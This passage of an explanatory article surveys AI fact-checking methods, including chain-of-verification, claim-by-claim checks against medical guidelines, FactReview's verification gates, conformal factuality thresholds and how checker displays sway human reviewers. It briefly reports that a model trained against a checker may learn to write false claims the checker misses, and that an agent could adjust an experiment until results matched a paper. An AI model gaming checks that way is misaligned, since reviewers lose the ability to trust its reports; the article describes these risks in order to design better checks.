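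Hiding the draft matters because a language model bases each new word on all the text before it and tends to repeat what is already there. If the prompt contains a list of New York politicians that includes Hillary Clinton, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. Without the list, it has to answer from what it learned in training.

A verification question can repeat the error it is meant to catch, as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" does. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether or not the fact was right. On one set of list questions, 22% of the names from the factored version were correct with open questions, compared with 19% with yes/no questions. The wording made no difference in the joint version, which fits this explanation because the model could already see the draft.

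The main results for Llama 65B were:

| Task | Measure | No checking | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | Correct names | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% | – |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | Correct names | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% | – |
| Short questions with several answers | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

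Checking removed some true statements along with the false ones. In the first task, the two-step version cut the wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The biographies lost a smaller share of their true statements. They shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3 on average, and multiplying those counts by the scores suggests that each lost about half a supported fact and nearly four unsupported ones.

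These results are from 2023, and the model is long out of date. The lasting finding is that a model can contradict its own error when it isn't shown the error. Even so, the search-based PerplexityAI was still better on very rare facts.

### What later work changed

A checker sometimes has to see the text, because some errors show up only when one reads the whole document. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a weaker kind of separation, having the model review the finished document in a fresh session without the conversation that produced it. On 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts with 150 seeded errors, the fresh session scored an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly below the fresh session. Hiding the conversation seems to help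 much less than hiding the claim, and all of these scores are too low to rely on.

Other researchers have moved the checking into training. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) built training examples in which a model answers a trivia question and a larger model writes a second question to test that answer. The first model answers the second question without seeing its earlier answer, then tries the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, the example ends with the model declining to answer.

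Such examples contain the model's own wrong answers, which ordinary training would reinforce. Altinisik and colleagues therefore kept the wrong answers as context but did not train the model to produce them. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 10.0% of questions, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. An older method, which trains a model to decline whatever it previously got wrong, reduced wrong answers to 6.9% but also reduced correct ones to 64.3%. The tests used short questions with known answers, so they don't establish that the habit would carry over to a long engineering report.

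Similar training exists for reasoning tasks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own solutions also improved the solutions. According to *FABSVer* (2026), which deals with mathematics, developers more often train models to solve and judge together. Some put the request to check in a separate prompt, and others add it as the next turn of the same conversation.

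Claim-by-claim checkers are now also used in training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two such methods. One rewards a model according to its VeriScore result, and the other penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. A model trained against a checker may have learned to write the kind of false claim that the checker misses. If a similar checker then marks the model's reports, the marks may be less reliable than the checker's test results suggest.

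### What a reviewer needs from the check

Chain-of-verification was built to rewrite answers. The user gets the final version, and the questions and answers are working notes. A reviewer needs those notes. For the list of politicians, they would look like this:

| Claim in the draft | Question | Answer without the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton was born in New York. | Where was Hillary Clinton born? | Chicago | conflict |
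| Donald Trump was born in New York. | Where was Donald Trump born? | Queens, New York City | match |
| Michael Bloomberg was born in New York. | Where was Michael Bloomberg born? | Boston | conflict |

A reader who receives only the corrected list can't tell that two of the first three names were wrong, so they don't know to read the rest of the draft more closely. As with a free-form critique, they also can't tell which of the remaining names the model checked.

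A silent correction may also be wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues give the example of a draft that says the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The model generates the question of when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836, and they write that the comparison step should detect an inconsistency. Both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic for the nine years in between. An automatic revision could replace a correct date with an incorrect one. A reviewer who can see the question would notice that the question is about a different event.

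Correcting a claim in one part of a long report can leave other parts that depend on the original claim unchanged. Suppose the model changes "three working pumps" to "two" in the Harrow Lane report, but a later chapter still relies on a spare pump. The engineer would have a report that contradicts itself and no record of why.

A checklist should leave the original text unchanged and put any proposed correction beside it. Each row needs the exact question the model was asked, the answer it gave before comparing that answer with the draft, and whether it judged the two to conflict. When both the draft and the answer come from the model's memory, a conflict doesn't show which is right, so the row also needs evidence from outside the model.

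### Checking against a trusted library

Vladika, Domres and colleagues, in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a system that checks medical answers against a library of treatment guidelines. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answers a question with the help of the seven library passages most similar to it.
2. The model splits the answer into claims, typically about seven.
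3. For each claim, the system retrieves seven passages afresh, and the model labels the claim TRUE or FALSE.
4. The model rewrites each FALSE claim and sends it back to step 3, for at most three rounds.
5. The model rewrites the whole answer using the corrected claims.

The third step needs new passages because the model already had the old ones when it made the mistake. A search based on a question about treating prostate cancer might return general advice on surgery and radiation, but checking a claim about a particular dose requires the passage that gives the dose. In tests, retrieving new passages increased both the share of false claims the system caught and the share of its flags that were right.

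The system repeats the check because a rewritten claim can also be false. Over three rounds, the average rate of false alarms fell from 2% to 1% and then to 0%. The system also treats the user's question as a source. Otherwise, it could label a patient's age FALSE just because no guideline mentions that patient.

Medical experts rated the results on four sets of questions. Vladika and colleagues had used the first set to choose the system's instructions and settings.

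| | Tuning set | Test set | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 on prostate cancer | 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 40 real patient cases | 65 from an earlier study |
| Claims | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Specificity | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Flagged claims that were false | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Hallucinations detected | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
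| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

Vladika and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions until the system caught 78% of the false claims in its tuning set, up from 44%. That figure overstates its performance elsewhere, since it caught only about half of the false claims in the other three sets. It rarely flagged a true claim, so a reviewer could take its FALSE labels seriously.

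The checker's TRUE labels are much weaker evidence than its FALSE labels. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false, and that the checker has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. It flags five false claims and about one true one. It labels the remaining 94 claims TRUE, but five of them are false. A TRUE label therefore reduces the chance of an error from 10% to about 5%, which is useful but doesn't justify leaving those claims unread.

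According to the abstract, the system detected up to 80% of hallucinations, but that figure doesn't match any of the four columns. It probably comes from a separate comparison of models on the tuning set, in which Google's MedGemma 27B detected 80%, although the abstract doesn't name the model. The abstract's other headline figure, an improvement in up to 50% of answers, comes from GPT-4o on the tumour board cases, so the two figures probably describe different models answering different questions.

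Hallucinations were also rare, at about 1% of the claims in the tuning set, or roughly four claims, so their detection rates are unstable. The sensitivity figures are a better guide because they include other errors, such as inaccuracies and missing context. Four physicians independently rated the claims in the test set. A single supervised scientist with medical training rated the tuning and tumour board sets.

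Half of the tumour board answers improved, even though sensitivity was lowest for them. They averaged 13 claims, about twice the average in the test set, and no guideline passage answered the questions directly, so there was more to correct. An answer could count as improved even if it still contained other false claims.

Automatic rewriting also introduced errors. On the tumour board set, 17% of the true claims that the system wrongly flagged became false when it rewrote them. With MedGemma on the tuning set, the figure was 44%. If the system had only shown its flags to a doctor, the doctor could have dismissed these as false alarms.

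The method didn't consistently improve answers more than *self-refine*, in which a model writes general feedback on its answer and then revises it. On an automatically scored medical test, self-refine raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points and claim-by-claim checking raised it by 1.1. The small Llama 3.2 3B gained 0.8 points from self-refine and 4.4 from claim-by-claim checking. But claim-by-claim checking also links each claim to a source, which self-refine doesn't do. When GPT-4o picked the guideline passage behind a claim, its first choice was right 75% of the time, and the right passage was among its top three 92% of the time. A checklist's evidence column should therefore list two or three passages for each claim.

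### The model's memory and outside documents

Memory and documents catch different errors:

| Error in the text | Checking from memory | Checking against documents |
|---|---|---|
| A slip about a well-known fact | Often catches it if the draft is hidden | Catches it if the search finds the right passage |
| A false belief the model acquired in training | Repeats it | Can catch it |
| A false statement about a recent or private matter, such as pump 3's inspection | Has nothing to go on | Can catch it if the record is in the library |
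| An error copied from a faulty document in the library | May catch it if the model learned otherwise | Confirms it |

Neither is the best way to check a calculation, which a program can simply run again.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) argues for having a model check claims using what it learned in training, without retrieving documents. This is faster, works where no suitable collection of documents exists, and can't be misled by irrelevant search results. It can also complement a search.

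The main danger is that models accept too many false claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on long answers in which people had labelled each claim. Without search, the false support rate was 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 61% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for the small Qwen3-8B. After Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to search and how to use the results, its rate fell to 36%.

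Web search doesn't guarantee a lower false support rate. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1 with web search, had a rate of 66%, slightly worse than GPT-4.1 alone, though the comparison isn't exact because the two systems also split the answers differently. Claude Opus 4.8 without search was also more accurate overall than any of the older search-based systems it was compared with.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, isolated the effect of search by giving the same model the same claims with and without retrieved evidence. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added the evidence:

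| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world claims, checked on the web | +21.6 | +6.8 |
| Biomedical claims written by experts | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Climate claims, checked on Wikipedia | +3.9 | +20.1 |
| Climate claims from social media, checked in scientific abstracts | −24.4 | −19.4 |

In the last row, the claims used everyday language and the 394,000 abstracts used technical terms, so the search often returned the wrong abstracts. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with ones chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four sets. They conclude that finding the evidence is the main bottleneck.

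A fact-checking system can still mislabel a claim after finding the right evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced evidence through a system built on a small Qwen model. The system was first given tiny libraries in which it could hardly miss the right passages. It still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the evidence supported or refuted them, and it had the complete evidence for 33 of these. In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself did not reach a verdict. In the other 18 it did, but automatic rules meant to catch unjustified verdicts overturned it.

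One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and correctly explained that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. A reviewer who saw only the label would search for evidence that the system had already found. Accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points when the full source collections replaced the tiny libraries, so both finding and reading the evidence matter.

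A citation doesn't prove that a claim came from the cited document. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered passages so they no longer contained the facts a model would give from memory. The model sometimes gave the remembered fact anyway and cited a passage that didn't contain it. A common type of checker, which scores how well a passage supports a statement, did no better than chance at telling these claims from properly sourced ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, it even gave the remembered claims higher average scores.

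A much simpler test, checking whether the cited passage contains the stated value, would have worked there. The value appeared in 96.5% of the passages cited for claims that came from the documents, but in none of the 35 cited for claims the model made from memory. A checklist program could search the cited passage for each number or name and warn the reviewer when it is missing. Paraphrases and converted units would cause some false alarms.

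Some systems combine the two sources by using memory for easy claims. In Wan, Tan and colleagues' *FaStfact* (2025), a model labels each claim from memory, and the system accepts the label only if the model gives it a high enough probability. It fetches whole web pages for the remaining claims, averaging about 7,000 words, while older systems used search snippets of about 24 words. Its labels exactly matched human labels for 85% of claims overall, but only 69% of claims in biographies.

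Confidence is an imperfect guide to which claims are easy to check. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence ones and 80% of low-confidence ones. They suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects, where a broad search returns several similar facts. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, and a checker can confuse the two years. Low-confidence claims tend to contain unusual names, which make the right page easy to find.

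When a model checks claims on a checklist, its memory is best used to decide where to search first. A verdict from memory gives the reviewer no source to open, and even confident verdicts will be wrong fairly often.

### Cost and speed

Checking claims separately takes many steps. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a typical 14-sentence answer, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, then 23 web searches and 23 more model calls to check them. This takes about 100 seconds in all. Vladika and colleagues' system uses about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as answering the question alone.

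VeriFastScore searches for evidence on each sentence, then has a small trained model extract and label all the claims in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall, but their average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give a ratio of 4.5.

The model's scores for whole answers closely follow VeriScore's, but its lists of claims differ more. It left out 15% of VeriScore's claims and labeled another 18% differently. It also gives no reasons for its labels. These shortcomings may be acceptable for ranking models, but a reviewer's checklist would be missing claims and explanations.

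Grouping related claims reduces the number of searches with less loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' system groups claims by the person or thing they concern and reuses evidence within each group. It averaged 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore and 107 for SAFE, and was more accurate than either.

Speed matters most when developers score thousands of answers or use a checker in training. At VeriScore's pace, checking a list of 120 claims would take about nine minutes, while an expert would need hours to do it by hand. A reviewer with one important report can use the slower checker if it is more accurate. More searching won't necessarily make a checker more accurate. In Pavlíček and colleagues' tests with tiny libraries, systems that planned follow-up searches used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy. With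 the full collections, the follow-up searches changed which passages the model read but didn't recover the lost accuracy.

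## Deciding which claims are marked verified, unverified or disputed

Once a checker has gathered evidence on a claim, a rule has to turn that evidence into a mark. Designers can write the rule by hand or derive it from outputs that people have already labelled. The rule sets how much support a claim needs to be marked verified.

### Why two marks are too few

Suppose two reports on Harrow Lane station each make 100 claims, and the city's records support 70 in each. In the first report, the records contradict 2 claims and don't cover the other 28. In the second, they contradict 28 and don't cover the other 2. If reviewers mark claims only as "supported" or "not supported", both reports score 70%, even though the second needs rewriting and the first may be a sound report on a badly documented station.

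Real outputs can look much like the first report. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), gpt-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% open. With only two marks, reviewers would have labeled nearly a third of the claims "not supported", and many readers would have taken that to mean false.

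The "refuted" label was also the least reliable of the three. A person reviewed 99 of the automatic labels, 33 of each kind, and counted only 24 claims as refuted, so at least 9 of the 33 "refuted" labels were wrong in that person's view. A reviewer should check the evidence behind a disputed mark before striking out the claim.

*CompareDR* (2026), which compares AI-written research reports, has instructions that help separate "unverified" claims from "disputed" ones. Failing to obtain a source doesn't count as a contradiction, and neither does evidence gathered under different operating conditions. The checker also gives two verdicts on each claim, one on whether the cited source supports it and one on whether any of the evidence does. A single mark would hide cases where a true claim has the wrong citation and needs a new one.

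CompareDR has a further label for partly supported claims, which a checklist can usually avoid by splitting them again.

### How FactReview gathers evidence

FactReview, the system that prepares checklists for peer reviewers, has an unusually explicit marking rule. It first tags each claim in a paper with the kinds of evidence it needs. Four agents, which are language models that can use tools, then do the checking:

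- The literature agent searches for earlier work that the paper leaves out, to see whether its ideas are really new. It also goes through the citations to see whether each source backs up the statement it is attached to.
- The theory agent redoes the derivations step by step, looking for skipped steps and unstated assumptions.
- The code agent compares the method described in the paper with the released code.
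- The experiment agent checks that each conclusion has an experiment behind it and that the comparisons are fair.

Some claims can only be settled by running the paper's code, so another agent runs it. A run counts as evidence only if it evaluates the same model as the claim, on the same part of the same dataset, with the same metric computed the same way. If a paper claims 95% accuracy on one dataset, a run that scores 91% on another neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

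When a run fails, the agent may take up to three rounds to fix software versions, file paths and launch settings. It may not change the experiment itself, because it could then adjust the experiment until the result agreed with the paper.

Yue and colleagues describe a paper on generating 3D city scenes from written instructions. An agent ran the paper's code with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district". Both runs finished and produced textures, but the program had sent identical descriptions to the part that draws them, so the instruction made no difference. FactReview flagged as questionable the paper's claim that text controls the scene. A model that assessed the paper in a single call marked the claim as supported.

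Evidence from running code is rare. Only 28 of the 300 test papers came with code, and only 8 of those yielded a usable run, so nearly all of FactReview's marks are based on reading. When Yue and colleagues removed the check on experimental design, the false support rate rose from 6.8% to 12.7%. On the 28 papers with code, removing the runs raised the rate from 6.5% to 8.0%.

### From evidence to a mark

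FactReview's four statuses fit the three marks as follows:

| FactReview status | Condition | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence covers the claim as stated. | verified |
| Flawed | The evidence shows an error that no reasonable explanation would remove. | disputed |
| Questioned | There is a specific concern that the authors might be able to answer, or the evidence is evenly balanced. | disputed |
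| Unverified | The evidence is too thin for any of the other three. | unverified |

Claims labelled "Flawed" or "Questioned" are both marked "disputed" because some evidence counts against them. The row should still show the original label, since the reviewer asks for a correction to a flawed claim and an explanation of a questioned one.

A *gate* decides whether a claim has enough support to be verified. Let *m* be the number of checks that apply to the claim and *n* the number that found sufficient support. The gate has three levels:

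- Lenient: *n* ≥ 1
- Moderate: *n* ≥ ⌈2*m*/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up
- Strict: *n* = *m*

For *m* = 4, the moderate level requires 8/3 ≈ 2.67, rounded up to 3. The number of supporting checks needed for other values of *m* is:

| Applicable checks (*m*) | Lenient | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The choice of level makes no difference to a claim with only one applicable check. A claim with none stays unverified at every level.

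A claim that a new method beats all earlier ones might have four applicable checks. The literature, the experimental design and the code support it, but the run ends without a clear result, so *n* = 3. The claim passes the lenient and moderate gates and fails the strict one. If the run had contradicted the claim, the claim would have failed every gate, because FactReview separately looks for unresolved contradictions. It also looks for evidence that covers less than the claim does.

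A stricter gate approves fewer faulty claims and fewer sound ones:

| How the mark was assigned | Sound claims marked supported | Faulty claims marked supported |
|---|---|---|
| FactReview's program, lenient gate | 84.7% | 10.4% |
| FactReview's program, moderate gate | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| A language model applying FactReview's rules | 80.9% | 12.4% |
| Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose agent | 81.7% | 15.3% |

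The test had 4,033 sound claims and 3,050 faulty ones. Moving from the lenient to the moderate gate therefore prevented about 110 false approvals and left about 290 more sound claims without a "supported" mark. That is two to three extra follow-ups for each error caught, which most reviewers would probably accept.

But 43% of these claims were faulty, partly because the sample favoured papers with many reported problems. If only 100 claims in 1,000 were faulty and the rates stayed the same, the moderate gate would prevent about 4 false approvals and remove the verified mark from 64 sound claims. Reviewers would have roughly 18 follow-ups for each false approval prevented. That may still be worthwhile for a pumping station, but it is hardly worthwhile for a newsletter.

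In FactReview, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and an ordinary program then applies the rules. When Yue and colleagues had a language model apply the rules instead, using the same claims and evidence, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. The program with the lenient gate approved more sound claims and fewer faulty ones than the model did, so the difference wasn't simply that the model approved claims more readily. There is little reason to have a model apply a rule that can be written as a program.

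The false support rate excludes the 2,320 claims that the annotators labelled "Unverified", so a system could mark all of these as supported without raising its rate. The annotators also started from a list of claims that FactReview had extracted, which may have favoured FactReview. FactReview's overall accuracy across the four statuses was 79.2%, while two annotators working independently agreed on 82.6% of 500 claims.

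### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

FactReview's gate uses a two-thirds threshold, but nothing in the gate justifies that share. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets such a threshold from labelled examples to meet a chosen error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this method to claims in AI answers.

Each claim first needs a score for how likely it is to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported the claim. People then label every claim in a set of *n* example outputs. Each example has a *safe threshold*, the lowest score at or above which all its claims are true.

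Let α be the share of outputs in which the user will tolerate an error. The method sorts the safe thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Suppose the city has labelled nine old reports, with safe thresholds of 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.66, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93, and accepts α = 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest value, 0.80. In a new report, only claims that score at least 0.80 pass.

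This works because a new report of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked by safe threshold with the nine old ones. In eight of those places, its safe threshold is 0.80 or lower, so every claim that passes is true. In general, the chance that all passing claims are true is at least 1 − α. If no two examples have the same safe threshold, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), which here gives a range of 80% to 90%. Nine examples can support a guarantee of at most 90%, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 examples.

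Mohri and Hashimoto deleted the claims that fell below the threshold. In GPT-4's biographies, this kept around half of the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On maths problems, deleting about 10% of the steps raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

A checklist would keep the low-scoring claims and mark them unverified rather than disputed, because a low score isn't evidence against a claim. A score based on repeated answers isn't really evidence for a claim either, since a model can repeat the same mistake five times. Scoring how well a document supports the claim is safer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small models trained for that task did as well as or better than large models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computing.

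### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to a whole output. At 80%, about one report in five may have false claims marked verified, with no limit on how many. Requiring every verified claim to be true is also very demanding for a list of 120 claims. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a weaker version, which guarantees that at least a chosen share of the verified claims is true.

The stated percentage is also an average over outputs. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), results on easy questions can exceed the target while results on hard ones fall short. Without strong assumptions, no method can give an exact guarantee for each question from a limited number of examples. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the gap by adjusting the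 scores to each question, but an engineer with one unusual report should still treat the percentage with caution.

The people who labelled the examples determine what counts as true. Mohri and Hashimoto used four labels (factual, subjective, unverifiable and false), then merged them into two by counting subjective statements as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect. Their guarantee therefore doesn't distinguish unverifiable claims from false ones, a limit shared by any two-way mark.

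### Thresholds for dependent steps

A threshold applied to each claim separately can break a chain of reasoning. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about points on a straight line. The solution works out the slope in two ways and sets the two expressions equal. The older method, which treats claims separately, deleted the second expression but kept the step "Setting these equal", so a reader could no longer tell what was being set equal.

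Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require *coherent factuality*, which means that each step must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the earlier steps that were kept. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. At each possible threshold, the method keeps the steps that score well enough, then removes any that depend on a removed step. People judge whether the remaining steps are sound, and the method picks the threshold as before.

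On competition maths problems, this method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the steps. If people judge the remaining steps directly, errors in the graph don't undermine the minimum guarantee, though they can cause sound steps to be removed. GPT-4o had trouble drawing the graph for long solutions with many claims. For biographies it produced nonsensical graphs with loops, because facts about a person's life mostly don't depend on one another.

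Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that with targets above 90%, hand-designed scores could remove up to 60% of the true claims. They trained a scoring program to keep as many true claims as possible, and it kept up to 141% more of them on competition maths. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead has the model produce answers whose claims already pass the threshold. That helps someone who needs an answer, but not a reviewer who has to judge an existing text.

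### When new outputs differ from the examples

All these guarantees assume that the new output comes from the same source as the labelled examples. If the city labelled nine reports by one model and then bought a different model, the ranking argument would no longer hold.

Chen and colleagues set thresholds on GPT-4's claims and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in maths. Some scoring methods kept the share on target by discarding many more true claims, but they didn't do so with other models.

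In another test, the researchers replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in biographies with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled examples brought the share back to the target, but many answers then had no claims left. An empty answer counts as error-free, so a system can meet its target by approving nothing. Anyone who reports such a guarantee should also report how many claims passed.

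The checker can change as well. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which uses the same method to control false alarms in classifiers, sets out a procedure for updates: freeze the new version, collect and score fresh examples, and recompute the threshold before using it. For a checklist, people would have to label a new set of reports each time, which is enough work that many users will be tempted to skip it.

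### What a mark should record

A mark can change when the claim stays the same, so the word "verified" alone tells a reviewer too little. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, labelled 800 claims that peer reviewers had made about papers. They did so once from the discussion between authors and reviewers, and once from the paper alone:

| Evidence consulted | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported | Not determined |
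|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| Paper alone | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

The same two models labelled the claims against each source, and a person settled the models' disagreements, but only 175 of the 800 claims received the same label both times. Each mark therefore needs a *scope*, a record of where the checker looked and under what conditions the evidence applies.

The entry also needs the gate level or threshold and the checker's name and version. On the same 60 papers, FactReview's false support rate was 7.2% with gpt-5.5 and 8.5% with Claude Opus 5.0.

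Recording the evidence and reasoning behind a mark lets others correct it later. In Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level training judged claims from AI research reports in their own fields. Working alone, they were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. They then reviewed verdicts and reasons proposed by increasingly capable AI agents, and after four rounds their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Part of the gain may come from seeing the same claims repeatedly. Huang and colleagues keep dated versions of every label and a log of changes, so a verdict can change in response to a better argument while the old one stays on record.

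For the second row of the Harrow Lane checklist, a full record might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Each pump can move 300 litres a second. |
| Mark | verified |
| Evidence | Flow tests of all three pumps, 2024, with a link to the measurements |
| Date of check | 12 May 2026 |
| Checker | Model name and version, moderate gate |
| Scope | City files only; condition of the pumps in 2024 |

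The engineer can see from the scope entry that the flow tests took place before pump 3 failed its inspection in March 2026. With a worn bearing, that pump may no longer move 300 litres a second, so she needs a new flow test before relying on the mark.

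## Showing the marks so that reviewers still check

A reviewer who sees a mark next to a claim may accept it and stop checking. Suppose the checker at Harrow Lane finds the wrong inspection report and marks "All three pumps passed inspection in March 2026" as verified. The passage it relied on reads "All three pumps passed inspection, 11 March 2024." If the row shows only the passage, the engineer has to compare it with the claim and will probably notice the year. If the row shows only the mark, she can't notice the error. If it shows both, she can catch the error only if she still reads the passage.

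### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this choice most directly, in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the US public to each judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered each study's location, technology, findings and recommendations, and the threats to the animal. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one gave the location of a Scottish study as Alberta, Canada.

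Each group of 54 people had a different kind of support. Only one group could open the full article, which came with a search function. Another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last had a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
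| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

With the explanations, people took little more than half the time and were about as accurate (the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant). But overall accuracy counts both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and a reviewer is there mainly to reject wrong ones. Because 70% of the answers were right, a person who accepted every answer would have scored 70%.

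The two rates can be worked out from the table. Let *h* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *c* the share of wrong answers that they rejected. Accuracy is then 0.7*h* + 0.3*c*, and acceptance is 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *c*). Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6*c* − 0.3. In the explanation group the difference was 80.8% − 86.5%, or −5.7 points, so *c* was about 40%. It was about 74% with the full article and 81% with passages. For every 100 answers, that means roughly:

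| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 30 | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |

The explanation group raised hardly any false alarms but missed most of the errors, which nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Irons and colleagues found that this group was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the others, yet felt just as sure of its judgments. Its members trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their articles or passages, but they put more trust in the AI that had written the answers.

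The gap was widest for answers that were lists or summaries, such as the main finding. For short answers such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. This supports keeping the claims on a checklist small, although the experiment didn't test splitting the longer answers.

The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes produced objections instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people rely on a checker biased towards approval. An independent checker should do less damage, and professionals with a stake in the result may be harder to sway than paid volunteers.

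Still, the result fits older research on automation, which Irons and colleagues use to explain it. People tend to do better work when a machine gathers information for them, but they are less likely to notice errors when it also recommends a decision, because they stop engaging with the material.

### When marks leave a reviewer worse off

Unlike those explanations, a checklist also draws attention to errors by marking some claims as disputed. Whether it helps overall depends on how well the reviewer still checks the other claims.

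Let *s* be the share of false claims that the checker flags, *b* the share that the reviewer would catch without any marks, and *r* the share of those the checker misses that she still catches when she sees the marks. If she follows up every flag, she catches *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* of the false claims. The marks help her find errors only if this is more than *b*, so *s* must exceed (*b* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

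Based on the experiment above, we can try 74% for *b* and 40% for *r*. The checker then has to catch about 57% of the false claims for the reviewer to do as well as she would without marks. The medical system described earlier caught about half of them on new questions. With that system, the reviewer would catch 50% + 50% × 40% = 70%, slightly fewer than without marks, though she would probably finish sooner. If she stayed alert enough to catch 60% of what the checker missed, she would catch 80%. If she still caught only 40% of what it missed, the checker would have to catch 67% of the false claims to reach the same total.

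These figures come from different tasks, and the errors a checker misses may also be harder for people to catch. Even so, the calculation is a reason to give the display as much attention as the checker.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

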